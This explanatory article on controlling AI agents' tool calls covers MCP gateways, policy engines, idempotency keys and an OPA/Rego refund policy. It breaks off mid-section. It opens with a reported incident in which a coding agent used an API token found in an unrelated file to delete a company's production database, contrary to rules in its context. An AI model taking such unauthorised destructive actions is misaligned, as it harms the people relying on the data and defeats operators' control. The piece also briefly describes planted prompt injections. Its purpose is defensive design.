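# Governing tool and API calls made by language-model agents: policy decisions, dry runs, idempotency and rollback

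## Why does an agent's tool call need a check outside the model?

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result and proposes the next one. The actions are tool calls, structured requests that name a tool and give its arguments. An agent can use them to pay out money, delete files, send mail or reconfigure a server. Governing tool calls means putting software between the proposal and the action. That software may refuse a call, hold it for a person to review, preview its effects, prevent a repeated call from taking effect twice, or help undo it. In April 2026 a small company temporarily lost its live database to a call that no such software had checked.

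On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what outsiders know about the events leading up to the deletion comes from the founder, Jer Crane, who posted an account on X the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it encountered a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do so, it used an API token, a string that proves a program may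 use a service, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single request, which contained the operation volumeDelete and the volume's identifier.

The backups disappeared along with the volume. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the volume itself, and Railway's documentation included the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". It is less clear whether they were physically stored there, and The Daily WTF, a site that critiques software disasters, doubted it. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the interface, while Railway held further copies off-site.

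Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS recovered, mostly because they appeared at different times. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* described a partial restoration with significant gaps, and Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover the past few months. Later reports superseded both. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported a restoration "apparently in full". Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quoted Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive had the data back within 30 minutes of stepping in. Those 30 minutes seem to count from when the two made direct contact, since Crane's first post complained of more than 30 hours without an answer. In the meantime, by his account, he spent a Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars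 and emails.

The request carried a valid token, and as Abdelwahab explained, Railway's API treated it as it would have treated a command from an engineer or a deployment script. But a token proves only that the caller holds it, not that anybody wanted the volume deleted. The Daily WTF defends the API's design on the grounds that somebody who calls an API with the proper credentials presumably means to. That presumption was reasonable enough while the callers were people, or scripts that people had written line by line, but in this case an agent made the call and nobody had asked for the deletion.

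### From prompt to tool call to result

The same gap exists in much duller settings. Take an invented example. A shop runs a support agent, and a customer who paid $480 writes in to say that part of the order arrived broken. The agent proposes to return $120 of the charge through a tool named issue_refund. The shop has three rules:

- Refunds of up to $100 go through automatically.
- Larger refunds go to a person, who decides.
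- The shop denies any refund above what remains unrefunded of the charge, whatever its size.

The denial overrides the other two rules. A request for $500 against this charge fails without reaching a person. A request for $90 also fails this way if the shop has already returned $400. The $120 request, on a charge with no earlier refunds, goes to a person.

The request comes about in four steps:

1. The harness, the program that runs the model in its loop, assembles a text. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message, and a description of each tool with the arguments it accepts.
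2. The model generates a continuation of that text, which may be a reply to the customer or a tool call.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness reads out the tool's name and arguments and executes the call or forwards it to other software.
4. The harness adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an answer without a further call.

In the message format of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for such calls, the refund request looks like this (without the block of metadata about the sender):

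```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "charge_id": "ch_1042",
      "amount": 120,
      "currency": "USD"
    }
  }
}
```

If the call goes through, the answer follows the pattern for tool results in the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
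    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Refunded $120 of charge ch_1042" }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

No money moves until the third step, and ordinary software performs that step. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) write a completed step as a triple of type, input and output, and a proposed step as a pair of type and input, because the output does not exist yet. A check on the pair can prevent a violation, while one that waits for the triple can only detect and record it. They add that the same agent may take a different path through the same task on every run, so a developer cannot rely on approving a single workflow in advance.

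### The protocol, the gateway and the two points of control

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, in 2024. Until then, developers had to write a custom connection for every new data source, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Under MCP, a tool's provider runs a server, and the agent's harness contains a client that connects to it. The client fetches the available tools with a tools/list request and uses one with tools/call. According to the software vendor Zuplo's glossary, the specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke a tool on its own, based on the context and the user's prompts.

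Because tools share a message format, a gateway, which is a proxy between agents and tools, can read the calls to many different tools. Every call routed through the gateway has to pass it. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) gives the revision of 28 July 2026 as the latest version of the Model Context Protocol. Under that revision, a call over HTTP must carry the method and the tool's name in its headers, and servers reject a request whose headers and body disagree (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The gateway can therefore sort calls without opening the body. For the refund, the headers show that the call is for issue_refund, but the $120 is in the body, so the gateway has to read the body to apply a rule about amounts.

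Engineers usually separate enforcing a decision from making it. The enforcement point, here the gateway, stops a call or forwards it. The decision point, often a policy engine, evaluates written rules against facts about the call and returns a verdict to the gateway. For the refund, the gateway sends the agent's identity, the tool, the charge and the amount. The decision point looks up how much of the charge the shop has already refunded, since the message doesn't contain that figure, and returns "escalate". The gateway then holds the call until a person decides. Because the rules are kept in one place, the shop can change its $100 limit without modifying the gateway, and several gateways can share the same rules.

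A policy check can control only the calls that reach it. The agent at PocketOS did not use Railway's MCP server. It sent its request straight to Railway's API with a command-line program and the token from the disk, so a gateway in front of the MCP server would not have received the request. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent itself consults the policy engine and may skip that step, from enforced compliance, where every proposed action must pass through the engine before it executes. They argue that only enforced compliance supports a guarantee that anyone can verify.

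### What an instruction in the prompt can and cannot do

If the shop wrote its three rules into the system prompt, the model would probably follow them most of the time. A model generates text according to probabilities that depend on the text before it, so an instruction not to refund more than $100 makes a call for $120 less likely. Kaptein and colleagues describe a prompt as shifting the distribution over an agent's possible paths away from the unwanted ones without removing any of them. If the model still produces the $120 call, the harness executes it.

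The remaining failures matter because agents run many times. Suppose a well-written instruction reduces the chance of a forbidden refund to one in a thousand per conversation. Over a thousand independent conversations, the chance of at least one such refund is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A better model lowers the rate per conversation, but the expected number of forbidden refunds still grows with the number of conversations a shop handles.

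The problem is worse because instructions reach the model through the same channel as everything else it reads. Kaptein and colleagues describe a support agent that retrieves a ticket containing planted instructions and acts on them. Similarly, a customer could tell the refund agent that a supervisor has already approved the full amount. The shop's rule and the customer's claim are both text in the model's context, and either may influence what it does next. A decision point that compares 120 with 100 doesn't take the customer's message as input.

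PocketOS had instructions in place. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requests them (git is a system for tracking versions of code). Crane presents this reply as a confession. The Daily WTF objects that a model cannot confess; it produces a plausible continuation, and it can list the broken rules because they are in its context. The objection is sound, but it doesn't change the practical lesson. By Crane's account, the quoted wording matched both Cursor's published system prompt and his own project's rules, so the agent very likely had the rule in its context when it sent the request. The rule was also about git, whereas the deletion went through a web API, so the prompt, read literally, might not have banned it. Crane concluded, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." He has an obvious interest in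 blaming his vendors, and The Daily WTF lists PocketOS's own mistakes, beginning with a key left in plain text, but his conclusion holds however one divides the blame.

A harder objection is that sensible permissions are enough, without a gateway or policy engine. The Daily WTF takes roughly this view, recommending a narrowly scoped key stored where an agent won't come across it. This is persuasive for PocketOS, since a token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion whatever the model generated. Such a token is itself a check outside the model, and a simple one. But PocketOS may not have been able to get one. Crane says that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway has several levels of access and that this token happened to have the broadest. The Daily WTF's writer tested the tokens and found that even the narrowest can do anything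 within one environment, so a key for changing production domains could still delete production volumes.

Permissions reach their limit sooner for the refund agent. It needs issue_refund to do its job, and a list of permitted tools can't distinguish a $20 refund from a $470 one. Kaptein and colleagues explain that standard access control considers who the agent is and what type of action it proposes, but ignores the arguments and everything that happened before. The shop's rules depend on an argument (the amount) and on history (earlier refunds), so some component has to check both before the call executes. Their paper makes a good case that such a check is necessary, but it is conceptual and has no experiments measuring how well one works.

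The instruction is still worth writing. An agent with the limit in its prompt will propose fewer calls that the gateway must block, and it can tell the customer at once that a refund above the limit needs a review.

### Four faults with different remedies

A check that refuses bad calls prevents only some faults. It helps to distinguish four kinds, because the remedy for one does little for the others.

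Some calls should not be made at all, such as a $500 refund on a $480 charge or the deletion at PocketOS. The facts that make them wrong exist before the calls run, so a written rule can stop them, or a person can when no rule settles the matter.

For other calls, nobody can tell from the request what will happen. The request to Railway identified the volume by a string of letters and digits that didn't show whether it belonged to staging or production. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That statement is poor evidence of what went on inside the model, but a human reviewer who saw only the request would also have had to guess. The refund tool could also have effects that the request doesn't show, such as cancelling the rest of the order. A dry run, which reports what a call would do without letting the effects stand, can supply the missing facts.

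A permitted call may also be executed twice. Suppose a person approves the $120 refund, the payment service returns the money, and the connection drops before the response arrives. The agent gets a timeout, cannot tell whether the refund went through, and tries again. None of the shop's three rules is certain to catch this. After the first refund, $360 remains, so the second request is not excessive, and a reviewer may well approve it. A $90 refund would go out twice without review. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request so that the service executes the request only once, even if the agent repeats it.

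A call can satisfy every rule, have clear effects, run exactly once and still be a mistake. The reviewer approves the $120 refund, and the next day it turns out that nothing was broken. It then matters whether anyone can restore the earlier state or offset the change. PocketOS recovered its data because Railway had off-site copies, and Railway has since delayed deletions through its API by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. The shop is in a weaker position because it cannot erase a refund that has reached the customer's card and can only ask for the money back.

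## Where can a call be stopped, and what does the checker know about the tool?

The $120 refund passes through up to four pieces of software before it reaches the customer's card: the harness, a gateway if the shop runs one, the MCP server that turns the call into a request to the payment service, and the payment service's API. Any of them can refuse the call, but each has different information, and that determines which of the shop's rules it can apply.

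| Where the check runs | User and task | Arguments | Current state of the target | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | The whole conversation | Yes, for every tool the harness runs | Only if it looks it up | Calls by other agents |
| Gateway | The caller's identity; the task only if the harness sends it | Yes, if it reads the body | Only if it looks it up | The conversation, and any call that takes another path |
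| MCP server | The caller's identity, if the server verifies it | Yes | Usually, through its own connection to the target | The conversation, and calls to other servers |
| Target API | Often just a credential | Yes, as the MCP server translated them | Yes | Who wanted the action, and why |

A hook in the harness is a function that runs just before the harness executes a call. It has the fullest record of the task, so it could hold back a refund the customer never asked for. It also covers tools that don't use MCP, such as a coding agent's built-in file editor. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that Claude Code, Visual Studio Code and GitHub Copilot all document permission checks in the harness or in a sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted access). The drawback is that a shop with three agents in three frameworks needs three hooks, and none of them can count the refunds the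 other two agents made.

A gateway replaces those hooks with one check, but it has no access to the conversation. Baran (2026), in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*, describes such a setup on the blog of Cerbos, which sells a policy engine. The gateway sends the request to the engine, with the MCP server as the resource, the tool as the action and the arguments as an attribute. If the engine refuses, the gateway returns HTTP 403 (forbidden), and the MCP server never receives the call. Baran contrasts this kind of gateway, which can only accept or refuse a request, with a hook inside a proxy, which can also rewrite it. Such a hook could in principle cut the refund from $120 to $100, but that would be a poor idea here because the agent may already have promised the customer $120.

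The gateway may also not know which user the agent is acting for. According to Baran, an access token under OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, determines whether its holder may reach an endpoint. When the token belongs to the agent, OAuth has no standard way to identify the user. A pair of draft standards from February 2026, known as COAZ, would fill this gap with a request to the decision point that names the human user as the subject and includes the agent in the context, along with the tool's name and arguments. Cerbos engineers contribute to the working group that wrote the drafts, and Baran says nobody has verified his integrations against them.

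The MCP server contains the tool's code, so a check there can use exact knowledge of what the tool does. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate inputs, implement access controls and limit the rate of calls. It only recommends corresponding measures for clients, such as asking the user to confirm sensitive operations and logging tool use. An individual's draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, reports that some servers nevertheless answer tool calls without verifying authentication. The shop also can't add its own $100 limit to the server's code if the refund tool comes from the payment company.

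Even a well-written server acts with its own credentials on behalf of many callers. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, calls this the "confused-deputy" position, in which a program with broad rights may use them for somebody who lacks them. The foundation recommends checking, on every call, that the caller is allowed to access the record in question, and giving the server a token that grants access only to what its tools need.

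The target API has the facts about the charge, and a check there applies whichever path the request took. This matters for the shop's rule against refunding more than remains of a charge. Suppose $80 is left and two agents each request $50 at the same moment. The gateway looks up the balance for both requests before either refund executes, gets $80 each time, and lets both through. The payment service updates the balance as it pays, so it can refuse the second. But the API has no information about the intent behind a request, and neither did Railway's API when the PocketOS agent sent a valid token. Railway later added a 48-hour delay on deletions, which works without that information.

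The $100 limit, by contrast, belongs in the gateway, where the caller is identifiable as an agent. The payment service could not sensibly apply it, because the shop's staff may refund larger sums through the same API. The ceiling on the total belongs in the payment service, perhaps with a copy in the gateway so that requests bound to fail are rejected early. Baran cites similar guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, which recommends checking authorization at every hop and at the final tool, API or data system, rather than relying on the first gateway alone. Duplicated rules can become inconsistent, but that seems a smaller risk than relying on a single check with no access to state.

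### Who should hold the credentials

A gateway can't control calls from an agent that has another route to the target. The main remedy is to keep the target's credentials away from the agent. The gateway, or the MCP server behind it, holds the payment service's key, and the agent holds a credential that only the gateway accepts. The payment service then refuses any request that bypasses the gateway, because the request lacks a valid key. PocketOS had the reverse arrangement, with a powerful token in a file the agent could read.

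Baran also restricts which network addresses the agent can reach. Withholding the key protects services that require one, and the network restriction also covers those that don't.

A gateway that holds the keys to every tool is a valuable target for attackers, so each key should still be as narrow as the provider allows. If the gateway fails, every tool call can also stop at once. According to Baran, the coalition advises that gateways for highly capable agents should fail closed, meaning that they refuse calls when they cannot complete the check, and that the operator should define a safe fallback, such as sending decisions to a person or halting the agent.

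### A refund request under the July 2026 revision

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 changed what a gateway finds in each message. Under the previous revision, of November 2025, a client that called a tool over HTTP first opened a session. It sent an "initialize" request with its protocol version and capabilities, and the server could reply with a session ID that the client attached to every later call. Model Context Protocol's list of changes records the removal of both the opening exchange and the session. Each request now carries its own version and capabilities. The refund looks like this:

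```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Authorization: Bearer AGENT_TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "charge_id": "ch_1042",
      "amount": 120,
      "currency": "USD"
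    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "ShopSupportAgent",
        "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The request travels as follows:

1. The client writes the body, including the `_meta` block. The version and the capabilities are compulsory. The client's name is a recommendation, and since the client supplies it, a gateway should take the caller's identity from the verified token.
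2. The client copies the version, the method and the tool's name into HTTP headers.
3. The gateway reads the headers and the body, gets its verdict, and forwards or refuses the request.
4. The MCP server compares the headers with the body. If they differ, or if a required header is missing, it must answer with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020, named HeaderMismatch.
5. If they agree, the server runs the tool and returns either a single JSON object or a stream that ends with the result.

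The fourth step compares the header with the body because a gateway that reads only the header could approve one call while the server executes a different one from the body. Older protocol versions lack this comparison. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore recommends that a gateway applying policy to copied headers first check the protocol version and reject requests whose version is missing or too old. A gateway in front of refunds can more simply read the body and decide on that, since the body is what the server will execute.

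A server can also have individual arguments copied into headers. It marks a parameter in the tool's definition with `x-mcp-header`, and conforming clients then have to send the value in a header whose name begins with `Mcp-Param-`. Strings, integers and booleans can be marked, but the type `number`, which allows decimals, can't. That restriction is easy to miss when the parameter is an amount of money. If the refund tool's amount were a marked `number`, HTTP clients would have to drop the whole tool from their list. If it were an integer in cents, the header `Mcp-Param-Amount: 12000` would let a gateway apply the $100 limit without opening the body. Server authors shouldn't mark passwords or personal data, because every intermediary can read the headers.

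A gateway holds the request body in memory while it decides, up to a maximum size, and Baran warns that the decision covers only the part that fits. MuleSoft's gateway has a default limit of 1 MB. A refund request is far smaller, but a tool that uploads documents could exceed it. A post from the Agentic AI Foundation sensibly concludes that a policy needs a way to check whether it received the complete request. If it did not, the safe choice is to refuse the call.

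A rule about an argument also depends on the argument keeping its name. If an update to the refund server renames `amount` to `amount_cents`, a rule that looks for `amount` finds nothing. Baran recommends denying calls with a missing attribute, so that the change causes an outage instead of a silent approval. Baran also recommends reviewing changes to tool definitions as carefully as changes to a public API. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for such gateways, lists detecting changed tool definitions as one of their functions.

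The form of a refusal affects what the agent can do next. An MCP server can report a failure as a protocol error, for malformed requests and unknown tools, or as a tool result with `isError` set to true. Clients should pass these tool results to the model so that it can correct itself. Passing on protocol errors is optional because, according to the Model Context Protocol, models are less likely to recover from them. If a gateway returns only a 403, the support agent may have nothing to tell the customer. It could give the reason if the gateway instead returned a tool result stating that the refund exceeds the unrefunded balance.

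If the connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client can no longer resume the stream and has to send the call again as a new request with a new ID. Because the ID changes, a retried refund needs an idempotency key to identify it as a repeat of the first request.

### What a gateway has to remember for itself

The protocol is now stateless, meaning that a server can handle each request without having received the previous ones. Any copy of a server can therefore answer any request, so operators can use a simple load balancer to spread traffic over several copies, with no shared storage (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

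For a gateway with rules about history, the change removes a convenience. Such a gateway could previously file calls under the session ID, and now has to choose some other key. None of the candidates is a perfect replacement:

- The caller's identity comes from a token that the gateway can verify. But if all of the shop's support conversations run under one service account, it lumps them together.
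- A handle is an identifier that a server creates and the model passes back as an ordinary argument, such as the number of a shopping basket. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, proposed handles as the substitute for sessions. The charge ID in the refund works the same way, and a gateway could use it to group all requests about one charge.
- A trace ID, which the client can place in `_meta`, links the records of one task across the harness, the gateway and the server. The client chooses it, so it is good for joining logs and weak as the basis of a limit.

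The gateway receives handles as text that a model wrote. Under the guidance for tool authors, a handle is "a name, not a capability", so the server should check on each call that the caller may use it, rather than treat possession as proof. According to Model Context Protocol's post on the release candidate, handles are useful because the model can read them, reason about them and carry them from one tool to another, which was impossible while the state was hidden in the transport. This helps the agent do its work but doesn't protect the gateway, because a model can also pass on the wrong handle.

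Keeping state in the gateway brings back some of the complexity that the protocol removed. Suppose the shop limits the agent to $1,000 of refunds a day and runs five copies of the gateway. If each copy keeps its own count, the agent could refund up to $5,000 a day. The copies need a shared record, updated so that two simultaneous calls can't both pass the check and together exceed the limit. According to an Agentic AI Foundation paper on the migration, statelessness moves governance from the transport into each request and the surrounding infrastructure. Its examples are permissions that each request must prove again and audit records that no longer depend on a session to connect them.

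The gateway needs such a record only for facts that no target system stores, such as the agent having read a confidential document earlier in the same task. It can look up other facts when it needs them, for example by querying the payment service for the refunded total.

Many gateways will handle both old and new traffic for some time. MuleSoft's *MCP Global Access Policy* lists the June 2025 revision as the newest it supports. Before writing rules based on the new headers, an operator should check that the gateway, clients and servers all implement those headers.

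### Refusing a call and hiding a tool

A model is unlikely to call a tool that isn't in its list, so filtering the list is a second form of control. Baran separates filtering from refusal, since a refused call leaves an attempt in the log and a hidden tool usually produces none. Hiding refund tools from an agent that handles only delivery questions also keeps it from planning around refunds, or wasting several turns retrying a call that the gateway will refuse each time.

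MuleSoft's policy lets the operator write Allow and Block rules that match tool names, either exactly or by a pattern. The gateway removes blocked tools from the list it returns and rejects any call to one with the error "Access denied to" followed by the tool's name. Block rules override Allow rules, regardless of order. Once any Allow rule exists, everything that matches no Allow rule becomes unavailable, which can surprise an operator. For example, allowing a family of public files also blocks every tool, because no tool's name matches the pattern. Since the rules match only names, they could block issue_refund but could not allow it only for refunds up to $100.

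A shop might want only its senior support agents to have the refund tool. MCP permits this because a server may return different tool lists depending on the authorization sent with the request. Since the July revision, the list may no longer vary by connection or change as a side effect of other calls. A shop therefore can't make the refund tool appear only after the agent has looked up an order on the same connection, and would need a per-call rule for that. Neither of the two proxies that Baran examined filters MCP's own tool list by caller. In his view, this reveals the tools' names but doesn't let callers use them, because the policy still denies the call.

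Caching complicates the filter a little. Each tool list now comes with a lifetime and a marker for whether intermediaries may share the stored copy among callers. A list that depends on the caller should be marked "private", or one agent could receive another's tools. The specification's example uses a lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds, so a client can keep offering a tool for up to five minutes after the operator withdraws it.

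These delays are harmless if the gateway also checks each call, but serious if the list is the only control, because a list, like a prompt instruction, only influences what a model proposes. Baran cites a verification standard from OWASP, a software-security organisation, that requires application logic or a policy engine, never the model, to enforce access decisions. He also warns that silently removing tools makes behaviour harder to explain afterwards, since the caller receives a normal response. The proxy should log each removal.

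### What a tool's own description is worth

A gateway with a rule for issue_refund needs no help from the tool's author. But an agent may have hundreds of tools from many servers, and somebody has to decide which ones need a rule. MCP lets a server describe its tools' behaviour through four optional annotations, introduced in the revision of March 2025:

| Hint | What "true" claims | Default | Possible use by a client |
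|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation when true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, beyond adding to it | true | Warn before the call when true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure when true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with external entities, such as websites | true | Treat the output as possibly untrusted when true |

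By default, a client should assume the worst case for a tool without annotations, which is that it changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with external systems. The hints about destruction and repetition matter only for tools that are not read-only.

The refund tool shows how coarse this vocabulary is. It is not read-only, and it is not safe to repeat without an idempotency key. It is harder to decide whether the tool is destructive. A refund adds a transaction and deletes nothing, so the tool's author could honestly set that hint to false, even though the shop may never recover the money. The hints also describe the tool as a whole, so a $20 refund and a $470 refund get the same hints.

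A more basic problem is that the server writes the hints, and the server may be wrong or dishonest. Reviewers raised this before the hints entered the protocol. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the hints would be useful if clients could trust them, and wondered how a client would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title. Model Context Protocol's blog post of March 2026 recounts the exchange and the compromise that followed. Everything became a hint, clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give trusted hints. The documentation of the project's TypeScript library, in Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, is stricter, stating that clients should never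 base tool-use decisions on hints from untrusted servers.

Hosmer's position is stronger than the compromise suggests, at least for the four behavioural hints. A client that follows the defaults already treats an unknown tool as destructive, so an untrusted server's confirmation adds nothing. Only a hint that the tool is safer would change the client's behaviour, and the client can't accept that from an untrusted server. Untrusted hints therefore help only where a client ignores the cautious defaults, which some clients do to varying degrees, according to the same post.

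The hints are useful for servers that the operator trusts. A company that runs its own MCP servers can let a policy engine read the hints as one input among several, in rules such as "no destructive tools without approval". According to the post, hints needn't be perfectly reliable if the engine compares them with other signals. The shop's gateway could keep its own register of reviewed tools and consult the hints only for tools missing from it, sending anything not marked read-only to a person. An incorrect hint could still let a harmful tool through, so this arrangement suits servers whose authors might make mistakes but wouldn't lie. Where a guarantee is necessary, the post recommends network controls or sandboxing.

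Many servers omit the hints, and most clients treat the user's decision to install a server as the only sign of trust. As of March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed the annotations in its approval prompts. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had enabled.

### Proposals for richer hints and checks before a call

Changes to MCP go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), and the March post listed five that would extend the vocabulary. SEP-1913, by authors from GitHub and OpenAI, covers trust and data sensitivity. SEP-1984 would add a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The other three are smaller and would each add a single hint, for unsafe output, secrets and trust respectively.

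One reason to label tools is that risk often comes from combining them. A tool that searches email is fairly safe alone but dangerous in a session where the agent also reads untrusted content and can send data out, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Labels for these three properties would let a client or gateway detect when all of them are present and require approval for the next outgoing message, though they cannot make a model resist planted instructions.

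*SEP-1862*, by Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), addresses the $20 and $470 refunds with a proposed method called `tools/resolve`. Before calling a tool, the client would use this method to get metadata specific to the intended arguments. For a file tool, the metadata could show that one operation only reads while another deletes. This would make hints more precise, but they would still come from the server and deserve only as much trust as the server does. Unlike a dry run, the method would describe the general kind of call rather than its actual effects.

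None of these proposals has become part of MCP. The April 2026 *Tool Annotations Charter* from Model Context Protocol lists four drafts under active discussion: SEP-1862, SEP-1913, SEP-1984 and SEP-2417 (on model preferences for tools). The group discussing them can only make recommendations. It has not settled whether annotations should change between calls, or whether tool results should carry them too. MCP's July revision included no new behavioural hints. Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, last added to on 5 October 2026, contains none of the seven SEPs, but it doesn't show whether their authors are still pursuing them. For SEP-1913, a contributor, kapil8811, submitted an experimental Python library in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, with labels for the sensitivity of data, its destinations and the severity of outcomes.

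Operators who control both ends can add their own labels now. A tool's definition has a `_meta` field for custom entries, so the shop could label its refund tool with an entry such as `com.example/moves-money` and write a gateway rule that reads it. Other companies' clients would ignore the label. The March post recommends this route to people with new ideas for annotations, so that a later proposal can be based on evidence from use.

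## How does a policy engine allow, deny or escalate a call?

A policy engine computes a function. Its inputs are the caller, the tool, the arguments and the context, which covers any other facts the rules need. Its output is one of three verdicts:

```
decide(caller, tool, arguments, context) → allow | deny | escalate
```

For the $120 refund, the context includes how much of the charge the shop has already refunded. As long as the rules depend only on the policy engine's inputs, the same inputs always produce the same verdict, so the shop can test its policy on made-up refunds before applying it to an agent's calls.

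*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness with such a function. The function takes the tool, the arguments, the running agent's state and the active policy, and returns ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY. PROMPT escalates the call by making the harness ask the host application to confirm it. Each rule has an outcome and tests the tool's name, the arguments and the state. It applies only if the call passes all three tests. After a denial, the harness adds a message to the model's context so the agent can try something else or explain the refusal.

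Many authorization systems can only allow or deny a call. With such a system, the shop would have to either pay out $120 without review or refuse a refund that a person would probably have approved. If a gateway needs to escalate a call but cannot reach a reviewer, it should deny the call.

### How Open Policy Agent evaluates rules

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine with no built-in support for refunds or agents. It evaluates rules written in a language called Rego against two JSON documents. The `input` document comes with each query and describes the current request. The `data` document holds information the operator loaded beforehand, such as the shop's $100 limit.

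Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* suggests reading a Rego rule as a name that has a value if every expression in its body is true. Otherwise, the rule has no value, and OPA treats it as undefined. Undefined differs from false, because a comparison with an undefined value is also undefined.

OPA's answer can be any JSON value, as Hinrichs and Sandall, in *Open Policy Agent Language Introduction*, show. A policy can therefore return a verdict together with a reason and the name of the rule that produced it. For a refund, the exchange has five steps:

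1. The gateway parses the call and verifies the caller's token.
2. It asks the billing system what the customer paid and how much of that the shop has refunded.
3. It posts these facts to OPA at the path of the rule, here `/v1/data/shop/refunds/decision`.
4. OPA evaluates the rule and returns its value under the key `result`.
5. The gateway forwards, refuses or holds the call.

OPA has no part in the fifth step. If the gateway ignores a denial, the refund goes through.

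For the $120 refund, the gateway sends this query, with all amounts in cents:

```json
{
  "input": {
    "caller": "support-agent",
    "tool": "issue_refund",
    "amount_cents": 12000,
    "currency": "USD",
    "charge": {
      "id": "ch_1042",
      "currency": "USD",
      "captured_cents": 48000,
      "refunded_cents": 0
    }
  }
}
```

### The refund policy in Rego

The shop's three rules fit into one short module. The limit is in the `data` document, as `data.limits.auto_refund_cents`, with the value 10000.

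```rego
package shop.refunds

default decision := {
    "verdict": "deny",
    "reason": "No rule covers this call",
    "rule": "default_deny"
}

remaining := input.charge.captured_cents - input.charge.refunded_cents

valid if {
    input.caller == "support-agent"
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    is_number(input.amount_cents)
    input.amount_cents > 0
    input.currency == input.charge.currency
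}

decision := {
    "verdict": "deny",
    "reason": "Refund exceeds the unrefunded balance",
    "rule": "over_balance"
} if {
    valid
    input.amount_cents > remaining
} else := {
    "verdict": "allow",
    "reason": "Refund is within the automatic limit",
    "rule": "auto_limit"
} if {
    valid
    input.amount_cents <= remaining
    is_number(data.limits.auto_refund_cents)
    input.amount_cents <= data.limits.auto_refund_cents
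} else := {
    "verdict": "escalate",
    "reason": "Refund needs a person's approval",
    "rule": "needs_review"
} if {
    valid
    input.amount_cents <= remaining
}
```

OPA tries the branches of an `else` chain in order and stops at the first match. With no earlier refunds on the charge, `remaining` is 48000 − 0 = 48000, and three requests come out as follows:

| Refund | `over_balance` | `auto_limit` | `needs_review` | Verdict |
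|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 6000 > 48000 is false | 6000 ≤ 48000 and 6000 ≤ 10000, so it matches | Not reached | allow |
| $120 | 12000 > 48000 is false | 12000 ≤ 10000 is false | 12000 ≤ 48000, so it matches | escalate |
| $500 | 50000 > 48000, so it matches | Not reached | Not reached | deny |

If the shop has already returned $400, `remaining` falls to 8000. A $90 refund then matches `over_balance`, and OPA returns "deny" even though the amount is below the automatic limit. The shop can test these cases automatically, since Rego's `with` keyword replaces the `input` and `data` documents with invented values.

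### When two rules match the same call

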